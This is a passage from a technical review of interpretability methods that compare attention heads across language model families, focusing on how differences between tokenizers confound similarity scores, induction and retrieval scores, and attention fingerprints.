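### The 67-model study

Maiorca and colleagues ran the largest comparison with both a floor and a ceiling. They compared 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. The documents came from 17 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, and included a few non-English texts. Each model read up to 2,048 tokens of a 12,000-character extract, and the researchers scored only the characters that every model covered.

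They did not compare full attention maps. For each token *j* in a text of *n* tokens, they calculated how much attention it received from the whole model:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{h} \left\lVert W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} \right\rVert \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=j}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

The inner sum is the total attention that token *j* receives in head *h*. The factor before it is the length of the vector that the token would add to the head's output, and *Z* makes the values sum to 1. The researchers then copied each token's value to its characters, converted the values to ranks and subtracted the average at each of 50 relative positions, which removes the general trend towards early tokens. They computed the Spearman correlation between models separately for each document.

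| | One model with the average of the others | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Same document | 0.867 | 0.761 |
| Different documents (floor) | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Ten retrained copies of Pythia-410M (ceiling) | 0.942 | 0.900 |

The floor is close to zero, so the agreement depends on the particular text. After rescaling, agreement between two models is (0.761 − 0.014)/(0.900 − 0.014), or 84% of the way from floor to ceiling. The 0.867 score is higher because averaging many models cancels out their individual differences. Agreement rises from 0.759 with one other model to 0.843 with the average of five and 0.863 with the average of 20. The 0.867 score is therefore not comparable with 0.900, which is a score between two models.

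The ceiling varies with model size. Agreement between a retrained copy and the average of the other nine is 0.781 for Pythia models with 14 million parameters, 0.914 for 70 million and 0.942 for 410 million. Most of the 67 models have more than 410 million parameters, so their ceiling is unknown. The 84% is therefore only a rough guide to how much the families share.

Training produces the agreement. Pythia-410M's profile had almost no correlation with the average profile of four trained models from other families before training, but the correlation was 0.84 afterward. The correlation stayed near zero until Pythia predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token, and most of the rise was complete by step 8,000 of 143,000. Copying values to characters therefore can't create this agreement by itself.

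### Whitespace, scrambled text and shared tokens

When Maiorca and colleagues kept only the punctuation, agreement between two models was 0.760, almost the same as on the full text. Agreement fell to 0.617 when they kept only characters that fall within a whitespace token for every model. Tokenizers differ in how they group spaces and line breaks, which could explain part of the drop. But these characters make up only 2.3% of the text, and a quarter of the documents contain none, so this estimate is less certain.

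The researchers also scrambled the text and compared models that share a tokenizer. In the Pythia group, agreement measured using attention without the value weights was 0.828 on real text, 0.720 on shuffled words and 0.597 on random tokens. Agreement on shuffled characters was between the figures for shuffled words and random tokens. The scrambled texts covered fewer characters, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

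Models that share a tokenizer therefore agree substantially even on meaningless input. They may all attend more to certain tokens whatever the context. Copying also raises their agreement because their values change at the same characters, unlike those of models with different tokenizers. So for a same-tokenizer pair, a score on random tokens is a stricter baseline than a score on different documents. Running the scrambled texts through pairs with different tokenizers would show how much of the 0.597 depends on having the same tokens.

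Across all 67 models, agreement between pairs was only 0.409 on three kinds of generated text: a repeated sentence, random strings of the four DNA letters, and rows of symbols. This drop could be because tokenizers can split DNA strings and symbols in very different ways, but it could also be because such text has little meaning.

### Why the pair classes do not isolate the tokenizer

Maiorca and colleagues also grouped the pairs by what the two models have in common:

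| Pair class | Pairs | Mean agreement | What the models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its chat-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 | weights, architecture, data, tokenizer |
| Image-reading model and the text model it builds on | 3 | 0.941 | weights, architecture, tokenizer |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.889 | data, tokenizer, most of the design |
| Pythia copies with different seeds, five sizes | 225 | 0.821 | everything except the seed |
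| Same architecture, different laboratory | 28 | 0.788 | architecture |
| Different laboratory, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.755 | none of these |

The Pythia copies score lower here than the 0.900 ceiling because this row includes the smallest models, which agree least. The first row confirms that chat-tuned versions make a poor ceiling, since at 0.968 they are closer to their base models than retrained copies of Pythia-410M are to each other.

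The tokenizer could explain any part of the drop from 0.889 within a family to 0.788 between laboratories, because models in a family share their tokenizer, their data and most of their design. The 28 pairs with the same architecture don't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the two models in a pair can differ in both tokenizer and data.

The remaining gap, from 0.788 to 0.755, is small compared with the standard deviations within the two classes, 0.060 and 0.088. The 113 pairs are not independent, because the same models appear in many of them. If they were independent, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass a conventional significance test.

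The study includes 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer in another analysis, which found that models with more similar predictions also have more similar attention profiles. But all of these pairs are within a single family, with 15 from Pythia, ten from Qwen2.5 and one from SmolLM2.

### High total agreement with different heads

Like the averaged maps of Liang and colleagues, a profile summed over heads can't show whether individual heads match. In a model with 1,024 equally weighted heads, moving all of one head's attention to different words changes the total by at most 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

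Maiorca and colleagues therefore calculated a second profile, which gives each head's share of the model's total weighted attention. It is very stable within a model. Profiles from two halves of the documents correlate at 0.99. To compare models whose heads have no natural correspondence, the researchers averaged the shares within ten bands of relative depth:

| Models | Correlation of per-head profiles |
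|---|---|
| Base model and a model derived from it | 0.990 |
| Same family | 0.783 |
| Same architecture, different family | 0.820 |
| Different architectures | 0.373 |
| Heads in random order | 0.000 |

Models with different architectures thus attend to similar words overall, but differ much more in which layers contribute most of that attention. Architecture also seems to matter more here than family, although the classes contain different sets of pairs. The tokenizer probably does not explain the low value of 0.373, since this profile sums over all tokens and does not require aligning the text. The profile measures how much each head contributes, not which words it attends to, so even a high correlation would not show that individual heads match.

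Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much heads differ when there is no tokenizer mismatch. They trained 24 versions of a small GPT-style model, with two, four or eight layers, and made 50 copies of each with different seeds. They added five copies each of two versions of GPT-2 small. For each head *h* in one copy *m*, they searched the same layer of every other copy *n* for the most similar head:

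$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\right)$$

Here *P* is a set of 100 short texts, *N* is the number of copies, and each *A* is a full attention map flattened into one list. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in the deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

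A cross-family score of 0.70 for a middle layer could therefore be as good as the score between copies of one model. Likewise, the 0.568 that *IAM* reports between Llama and Qwen heads should probably be judged against a value well below 1. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the models, texts and search differ.

The 0.70 may also overstate the match, because the models' configuration adds a start token by default, and a shared attention sink on that token raises the cosine. Text length matters too. Stability fell sharply when Bali and colleagues went from 5 to 50 tokens, but some of this fall may come from how the score is calculated. The top-left cell of every causal map is 1, which makes any two maps more alike. For a head that attends evenly, this cell accounts for 44% of the sum of squares in a 5-token map but only 22% in a 50-token map, so longer texts give two heads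 more room to differ.

The training method also changes the ceiling. Replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads in the 8- and 12-layer models more stable, with almost no change in prediction quality. Hidden states, which combine the output of all heads, were more stable than the heads. So different sets of heads can apparently lead to similar results, even when the tokenizer, data and architecture are the same.

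### One model, two tokenizations

The most direct way to test the effect of token splits is to run one model twice on the same text, once with its usual tokens and once with different ones. The weights stay the same, so each head can be compared with itself, without a search for a matching head. If the tokens were also the same, the two attention maps would be identical apart from rounding, so any larger difference comes from the new splits and from how the researcher pools the tokens.

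The new splits should imitate the other model's. For Llama with Qwen's boundaries, the steps are:

1. Run Qwen's tokenizer and record where its tokens end.
2. Cut the text at those places as well as at Llama's own token ends.
3. Encode each piece with Llama's vocabulary, using several tokens where no single token fits.
4. Run Llama on the result, with the same start token as before.
5. Pool both runs onto the spans that Llama and Qwen share, and compare them head by head.

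Splitting 365 into single digits gives Llama the same token boundaries as Qwen. Qwen's input can't be changed to match Llama's original single token, because Qwen has no token for the whole number. Since a model's input can be split more finely but not more coarsely, the test has to go in both directions, adding Qwen's extra boundaries to Llama's input and Llama's extra boundaries to Qwen's.

Random splits are easier to produce but less realistic. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes three methods: repeatedly splitting tokens at random, splitting text into single characters, and BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability. The first two change a large share of the words, so they would greatly exaggerate the mismatch between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which split most English text in the same places. BPE-dropout with a low probability comes closer to the real mismatch.

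The main weakness of this control is that the new splits are unfamiliar to the model, whereas Qwen's own tokens are familiar to Qwen. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of their performance chat-tuned models kept on 20 English benchmarks with random splits:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

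The loss is larger in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell most in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. A control run only on Llama would therefore probably show a larger tokenizer effect than one run on Qwen or Gemma. A study should report results for both models and the change in each model's prediction error.

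Zheng and colleagues found that base models produce garbled text after unusual splits, while chat-tuned models do not. They attribute this to base models understanding the input but continuing what look like spelling mistakes. If so, unusual splits may disturb base models' attention to the input less than their output suggests, but the experiments did not measure attention.

Measurements of hidden states suggest that models become partly insensitive to how text is split into tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B coding prompts with alternative splits and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved. During training, this shift shrank in the layers they examined, except the final one, where it grew. The average shift for prompts with typing errors, which they used as a comparison, followed the same pattern.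 Later attention layers compute their queries and keys from these hidden states, so attention maps may also become less sensitive to splits, though the last token of one model is limited evidence.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) draws 50 tokenizations of each of the 1,000 most common English words and measures, at every layer, how far the last token's hidden state is from its usual value. The same design would also work well for attention. Replacing the hidden state with a pooled row of attention would show how splitting a word differently affects attention at each layer.

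### One tokenizer, different laboratories

Some laboratories reuse another's tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, point out that Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and that MPT-7B-8k and Pythia both use the one from GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-J also uses GPT-2's. These models allow a test with the tokenizer and the laboratory crossed:

| | GPT-J (GPT-2's tokenizer) | Pythia (GPT-NeoX's tokenizer) |
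|---|---|---|
| **OPT** (GPT-2's tokenizer) | same tokenizer | different tokenizers |
| **MPT** (GPT-NeoX's tokenizer) | different tokenizers | same tokenizer |

GPT-J-6B and Pythia-6.9B make a good pair of columns because EleutherAI released both, trained both on the Pile and gave both a rotary position encoding. If the tokenizer matters, OPT should be closer to GPT-J, and MPT should be closer to Pythia. The average advantage of a shared tokenizer is

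$$T = \tfrac12\big[s(\text{OPT, GPT-J}) - s(\text{OPT, Pythia}) + s(\text{MPT, Pythia}) - s(\text{MPT, GPT-J})\big]$$

where *s* is the similarity score. With invented scores of 0.80, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78, in that order, *T* is 0.02. If Pythia simply agreed less with every other model, that would lower one positive and one negative term and cancel out. OPT, GPT-J and Pythia are all among the 67 models of Maiorca and colleagues, so half of this test needs no new data.

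Models that share a tokenizer can still receive different input. OPT's usual settings add a start token and GPT-J's do not, so the researcher has to match these settings first. The result applies only to the difference between these two tokenizers, which is large for code with many spaces and smaller for ordinary prose.

Training data is the main confound when testing for a tokenizer effect. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by their outputs, reports a similarity of 0.43 between Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share both training data and a tokenizer. Cerebras-GPT, which another organisation trained on the same data with a different tokenizer, still has a similarity of 0.35 to Pythia, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Most of the similarity therefore remains when the tokenizer and developer change. A researcher who compared only Pythia with GPT-NeoX could easily attribute an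 effect of the data to the tokenizer.

Where no crossed pairs exist, researchers can still measure how much the tokenizers differ. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) groups models by tokenizer and calculates how much their vocabularies overlap after removing space markers. Most families shared a large part of their vocabulary, often more than 60%, but the early BERT models shared less than 16% with any other group. A correlation between vocabulary overlap and attention similarity would suggest that tokenizers affect attention patterns, but models with similar vocabularies are often similar in age and design too, which could also explain the correlation.

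### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

A cleaner test requires training models that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 such models with about a billion parameters each, using the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, the same mix of data in five languages and the same number of training steps. The set includes the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, so it covers all four families. gpt-oss uses a variant of GPT-4o's tokenizer.

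The models also have the same starting weights. The researchers merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each token a single starting vector, so a token in two vocabularies starts with the same vector in both models. The attention heads also start out identical, so head 7 in the Qwen-tokenizer model might still resemble head 7 in the Gemma-tokenizer model after training. A study could test this by comparing how similar same-numbered heads are with how similar each head is to its best match from a search.

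The paper measures accuracy on altered text rather than attention. Changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual formatting lowered accuracy by a relative 25% on average with GPT-2's tokenizer and 26% with those of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Similar averages don't imply similar attention, but the models are public, so anyone can compare their attention patterns.

Suppose the real Qwen3 and Gemma 2 have a similarity of 0.70, and the two models with their tokenizers have 0.88. If retrained copies with one tokenizer score 0.92, the tokenizer accounts for a drop of about 0.04, and a further 0.18 comes from everything else. The subtraction has three weak points:

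- The suite has one main model per tokenizer, so the ceiling of 0.92 would require training at least one more copy.
- The shared starting weights may make the models more alike than independent training runs would be.
- Each model saw the same number of tokens and therefore different amounts of text, from about 100 gigabytes with single bytes as tokens to 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

The researchers trained the models on equal numbers of tokens because using the same text for every model would have required different numbers of training steps. As a check, they trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

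*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) adds a second suite, VISTA, which uses the original Llama architecture. The suite has models of about 130 million and 350 million parameters and keeps all other settings fixed across tokenizers. Researchers can use the two sizes to check whether the tokenizer's effect grows or shrinks with model size.

These suites show how the tokenizer affects what a model learns, which can't be tested by feeding one model two tokenizations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add six-digit numbers. The model learned number vectors that encode the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 when its tokens had three digits, but not when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found a related effect in small arithmetic models. Just before the answer,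 models that write it as one token had encoded all three of its digits, while models that write one digit at a time had encoded only the first digit they would write. Neither experiment measured attention, but models that learn different features probably also need to attend to different things.

### Whole words and split words

In any cross-family comparison, researchers can separate the words that both models keep whole from the words that at least one model splits, without retraining or rerunning either model. If Llama and Qwen differ just as much on the words both keep whole, the difference on those words can't come from splits within them. Splits elsewhere in the text can still have an effect, because they change the distances between words and the attention available to each word.

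A lower score on split words needs more care, because tokenizers mostly split rare words and names, which models may handle less consistently anyway. A same-tokenizer pair scored on the same two groups shows how much of the drop comes from the words themselves. In an invented case:

| | Words whole in both tokenizers | Words that one tokenizer splits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with Qwen | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
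| Llama with Llama | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The Llama pair also does worse on the rarer words, although its two models receive identical tokens. Only the extra drop of 0.12 is therefore evidence of a tokenizer effect.

Another control is to hold the number of tokens constant. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) repeated its experiments with only two-token words, because rare words might show stronger effects simply by having more tokens. The results were in line with the originals. The same control helps whenever a change to the text also changes its tokens. For example, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that writing a phrase in capitals within lower-case text draws more attention to it in Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. Capitals often change how a tokenizer splits a word, so words with the same number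 of tokens in both forms give the clearest evidence about the effect of capitals.

### Splitting a gap into parts

The opening example, with 0.90 for two Llama models and 0.68 for Llama and Qwen, shows how several of these controls fit together. All numbers are invented. The score is the average cosine similarity of matched heads, with keys summed and start tokens removed, and the Qwen model has about the same size as the larger Llama model. The researcher runs each comparison with two query rules:

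| Comparison | Mean over a word's tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama with large Llama, on Llama's own tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same pair, pooled onto the Llama–Qwen spans | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| The same pair, with the large Llama reading Qwen's extra splits | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Small Llama with Qwen | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Each step down the table changes one more thing, so the differences between neighbouring rows divide the gap:

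| Part of the gap | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: merging tokens into the shared spans | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Different splits: uneven pooling and changed attention | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Remainder | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| **Total** | **0.22** | **0.29** |

The total difference between Llama and Qwen depends heavily on the query rule, so the figure of 0.29 partly reflects the last-token rule. The difference that remains after these corrections barely changes and is at least 0.12 under both rules.

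The alignment part can also be negative, since merging tokens often makes two models look more alike. It is small here because both Llama models have the same tokens in every span. Pooling causes problems when one model splits a word that the other keeps whole, but these problems appear only in the next step, together with the real change in attention.

The remainder includes differences in data and architecture, but also any behavior that each model learned from training with its own tokenizer, so it is not a pure family effect. It may be too small, because unfamiliar splits can disrupt Llama more than Qwen's own tokens disrupt Qwen, or too large, because Llama cannot reproduce tokens that are longer than its own. Repeating the calculation on resampled documents gives each part a margin of error, and a part as small as 0.02 may not differ reliably from zero.

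## Comparing heads without matching positions

Every comparison described so far begins by lining up two attention maps. A researcher can avoid that step by using only text that every tokenizer splits in the same places, or by reducing each head or model to a few numbers and comparing those. Both methods still depend on the tokenizer, though in a less obvious way.

### Text that every tokenizer splits the same way

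If every word in a prompt is one token for every model, all the attention maps have the same size, and a given cell covers the same pair of words in each (apart from any start token). Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, built such prompts for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The prompts use 42 names, six places and six objects.

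Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use a weaker filter that covers only the key words. They estimate what a head does from its weights, without running the model. For each head they compute

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where *E* holds the input vectors of all tokens, *W*<sub>VO</sub> is the head's value and output weights, and *U* turns vectors back into token scores. The entry for tokens *s* and *t* measures how strongly the head promotes *t* when it attends to *s*. The head's score for a relation, such as country to capital, is the share of word pairs (*s*, *t*) for which *t* is among the *k* highest entries in the row of *s*. Both words have to be single tokens, so the list of pairs depends on the tokenizer:

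| Relation | Llama 3.1 | Pythia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 450 | 432 | 436 |
| Country to capital | 45 | 32 | 43 |
| Year to following year | dropped | 147 | 133 |
| English to French | 32 | dropped | dropped |

They dropped lists with 30 pairs or fewer. The years disappear for Llama 3.1 because none of its tokens has more than three digits.

Filtering the pairs separately for each tokenizer gives each model a different test. Suppose a Llama head gets 30 of the 32 pairs shared with Pythia right, but only 3 of the 13 pairs that pass only Llama's filter. It scores 0.94 on the shared pairs and 0.73 on all 45 Llama pairs. A comparison across families should therefore use only the pairs that pass the filter for every model.

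Vocabulary size also affects the score. Elhelo and Geva set *k* to 25 for Llama 3.1 and 10 for the other models because Llama's larger vocabulary has more versions of the same word. For "water", these include tokens with and without a space or a capital letter, and words in other languages. These versions can push the right answer down the ranking.

The main drawback of this filter is that it biases the sample towards common words. Rare surnames, drug names and technical terms mostly fail the test. The filter removed between 10% and 14% of the words for the copying relation, even though these came from the 10,000 most frequent words in English. It also removes every word that a model splits into several tokens, so agreement on single-token words is weak evidence of agreement on names or numbers.

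A prompt's design can exclude common items too. One of Xu's tasks requires years that split into a century and a two-digit ending. All three tokenizers merge years beginning with 19 differently, so the test leaves out the twentieth century.

Elhelo and Geva tested whether their scores also hold for split words in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They correlated each head's score with its actual output on word pairs whose first word spans several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation either rose or fell by at most 0.05 compared with single-token words. In the other 11, it fell by at most 0.13. These results suggest that the scores still describe what heads output once they attend to a split word, but they do not test where heads attend.

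### Induction scores

Instead of comparing maps, a researcher can score how well each head performs a known operation. Induction heads, for example, attend to B after "A B … A". The usual test repeats a list of *T* random tokens and measures how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{(h)}_{T+i,\; i+1}$$

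A score of 1 means the head always attends to the right token. Each model can receive random tokens from its own vocabulary, so the test needs no alignment. But a random draw from Gemma's 262,000 tokens contains many more rare and non-English strings than a draw from GPT-2's 50,000. Drawing from words that are single tokens in every model gives all of them the same text, but biases the test towards common words. Sinks also limit the score, since a head that keeps 0.57 of its attention on the first token cannot score above 0.43 on the rest.

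On ordinary text, the tokenizer also changes how many repeated patterns a head can continue. Suppose "unhappiness" occurs twice, with different words after it. Model B splits the word into *un*, *happi* and *ness*, so the second *un* can attend to the first *happi*, and the second *happi* to the first *ness*. Both lead to the correct next token. In model A, the word is a single token, so there is no pattern within it to continue.

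Some studies divide the attention on the target by a baseline. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its attention to the target is at least 50 times a uniform baseline. If that baseline is the remaining attention divided equally among the other tokens, a head with attention *a* on the target in a text of *n* tokens has a ratio of

$$\frac{a\,(n-1)}{1-a}$$

With *a* = 0.5, the ratio is 49 for a text of 50 tokens and 59 for a text of 60. The same behaviour can fall below the threshold with one tokenizer and above it with another.

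### Retrieval scores and the three chances

Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. To find them, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. A head copies a token if the model is generating that token, and the head's highest attention weight is on the same token inside the needle. With *g*<sub>h</sub> for the tokens that head *h* copies and *k* for the needle's tokens, the score is

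$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if the average was at least 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads in models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families met this threshold.

Because the score counts tokens, a head has more chances to copy a word that is split into more tokens. Suppose a head copies each token with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the answer contains "unhappiness", which is one token in model A and three in model B, the head copies an average of 0.3 tokens of the word in A and 0.9 in B. If the needle consisted only of this word, dividing by its length in tokens would cancel the difference. Wu and colleagues also report how often a head copies *at least one* token, without a similar correction.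 For this word, that measure would be 0.30 in model A and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 in model B.

Dividing by length doesn't cancel the difference in a longer needle either. Suppose a needle has 12 words, each a single token in model A, and model B splits only "unhappiness", into three tokens. A head that copies only this word scores 1/12, or 0.08, in model A and 3/14, or 0.21, in model B. With the threshold of 0.1, it counts as a retrieval head in B but not in A.

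Splitting can also lower the score. For example, a head might give "unhappiness" 0.6 of its attention and another word 0.25. If model B splits "unhappiness" into three fragments that get 0.2 each, the other word becomes the token with the most attention, and the head scores zero.

Summing attention within words before looking for the highest weight corrects the second error. To correct the first, the researcher can give every word equal influence:

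$$R^{\text{word}}_h = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \frac{c_w}{n_w}$$

Here *W* is the number of words in the needle, *n*<sub>w</sub> the number of tokens in word *w*, and *c*<sub>w</sub> how many of them the head copied. The head that copies only the long word now scores 1/12 in both models. The models still differ in one way, because once a model has written *un*, an induction head can find *happi* and *ness* by matching the previous fragment, even if that head did not help find the word.

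Thresholds also make it hard to compare counts of retrieval heads across families. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) tuned the threshold separately for each family, to 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3. The resulting counts are not comparable, so a study should report the whole distribution of scores. Ma and Okazaki use that distribution themselves. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this training raised a benchmark average by 2.28 points for Llama 3.1 8B, where most of the retrieval score is concentrated in a few heads, and by 0.89 points for Qwen3 8B, where it is spread across more heads.

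### Which head corresponds to which

A score for each head still leaves open which heads to compare. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. From the same data, both models wrote a description of a restaurant and wrongly said that it was open every day from Monday to Sunday. For the word "Sunday", the researchers calculated each head's lookback ratio,

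$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{A}_{\text{response}}}$$

where the two terms are the average attention per token to the prompt and to the response so far. Across the 1,024 pairs of heads at the same layer and position, the two models' ratios had a correlation of only 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

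Splits inside the word cannot explain this, because "Sunday" is one token in both models. The choice of day mattered because Llama 2 splits "Wednesday" into three tokens, while Mistral keeps it whole. The two responses were different texts, which could have lowered the correlation. But the result held for 104 other wrong words that were single tokens in both models, with a mean correlation of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.19. Wu and colleagues found the same with retrieval scores, where correlations by position were below 0.1 between families and above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants.

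We should expect a low correlation because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their output weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. Only models that descend from the same trained weights share a numbering. Layers do have a meaningful order, though models can differ in how many they have.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested pairing layers by relative depth, then matching their heads with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. Suppose two heads in one model have average lookback ratios of 0.8 and 0.3, and two in the other have 0.35 and 0.9. Pairing them in order gives a total difference of 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, and the swapped pairing gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the algorithm chooses the swapped one. Unlike the search in *IAM*, this method cannot match one head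 to hundreds of others.

Matching heads on a single average is weak, however. The best pairing ranks both lists and pairs heads of equal rank, so even unrelated heads can look well matched. Testing on new text won't expose the error if each head's average is stable. The researcher has to check the pairs on a different measure, such as the induction score.

Matching helped only a little in the researchers' own test. They trained a classifier on lookback ratios from five models to detect false statements by a sixth. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier averaged 51.5 without matching and 57.1 with it.

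The ratio also still depends partly on the tokenizer, because it averages attention over tokens. A head that divides its attention equally between a prompt of 400 tokens and a response of 100 has a ratio of 0.20. If another tokenizer splits the same prompt into 500 tokens, the ratio falls to 0.17.

### Fingerprints and learned comparisons

Other methods avoid matching heads altogether. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, build a fingerprint of a model's attention to find out whether someone derived it from another model. The steps are:

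1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about parallel lines.
2. Run both prompts of a pair through the model with its own tokenizer and subtract one attention map from the other, head by head.
3. Keep the three largest singular values of each difference, which measure the strength of its main patterns.
4. Collect these values in a table *F* with one row per prompt pair.

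To compare two models, they compute the dot products between all rows of *F*, which gives a 60-by-60 table *K* for each model. After centring both tables, they take the cosine similarity between them, a measure called CKA:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar{K}, \bar{K}' \rangle}{\lVert \bar{K} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{K}' \rVert}$$

The score is high if both models respond similarly to the same prompt pairs. The models can have different numbers of heads, in any order, and their tokens don't have to be matched.

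The fingerprint still depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Reordering a map's rows or columns leaves its singular values unchanged, but splitting a row or column changes them. Suppose the changed word makes "grew" move 0.3 of its attention from "the" to "unhappiness". In model A, the difference has one non-zero row, with entries −0.3 and 0.3, and its only non-zero singular value is the length of that row, 0.42. In model B, which splits "unhappiness" into three fragments, each fragment gains 0.1 and the value is 0.35. Splitting the attending word increases the value instead. If "grew" were split into three fragments and each moved 0.3 between the same two single tokens, the value would be 0.73.

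CKA cancels the effect of multiplying every fingerprint value by the same factor, but split words affect some prompts more than others. The edited word can also give the two prompts in a pair different numbers of tokens. The method then shrinks the larger map by averaging neighbouring cells, and which pairs need this step depends on the tokenizer.

Subtracting the maps removes anything that stays constant between the two prompts, such as a fixed attention sink. It lowered the average score between unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16, while models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged 0.99. Llama 3-8B scored only 0.23 against Llama-2-7B, no closer than other families. These figures support using the method to test whether one model descends from another, but they don't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because derived models normally inherit it. The models of Altıntaş and colleagues, which differ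 only in their tokenizers, would be suitable for testing that effect.

FuseLLM-7B's CKA score of 0.79 with MPT-7B is not safe evidence that models with different tokenizers can score highly. FuseLLM-7B combines the behaviour of Llama-2-7B, MPT-7B and a third model. It scores 0.996 with Llama-2-7B, but Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B score only 0.22 with each other. CKA is a cosine, so the scores of 0.996, 0.79 and 0.22 correspond to angles of 5°, 38° and 77°. If all three scores came from the same prompts and settings, the largest angle could be at most the sum of the other two, 43°. It is 77°, so the prompts or settings must have differed.

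*LEMON* learns the comparison with a neural network that takes attention maps as input and gives the same output whatever the order of the heads. Trained on five models and tested on a sixth, its best version averaged 69.4 at detecting false statements. A version whose output depended on head order reached 58.7. Attention therefore carries some information in a form that several families share. Not all of the 69.4 comes from attention, though, because the network also receives the probability of each token and reached 64.5 with those probabilities alone.

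Methods that compare heads without matching positions still use tokens as their units. *LEMON* groups the response into windows of eight tokens and discards attention weights below 0.1, so a weight of 0.24 on a whole word is kept, but weights of 0.08 on each of three fragments are dropped. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on heads' outputs rather than attention weights to find the heads involved in functions such as retrieval or calculation in Llama, Qwen and Yi models. But they average each head's output over the five most important tokens of an answer, which could be five words in one model and two in another.

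### The same pattern with a different effect

All these scores describe where heads attend or what they write, and heads with the same pattern can matter very differently to the model's answer. Xu tested this with the prompts about Mary and John. For each head, the study measured how much more attention the last token gave to the right name than to the repeated one. It then removed the five highest-scoring heads by replacing their output with its average. The study repeated the removal for heads that attend to the repeated name and for heads that attend to the previous token. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

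| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads in the same layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |

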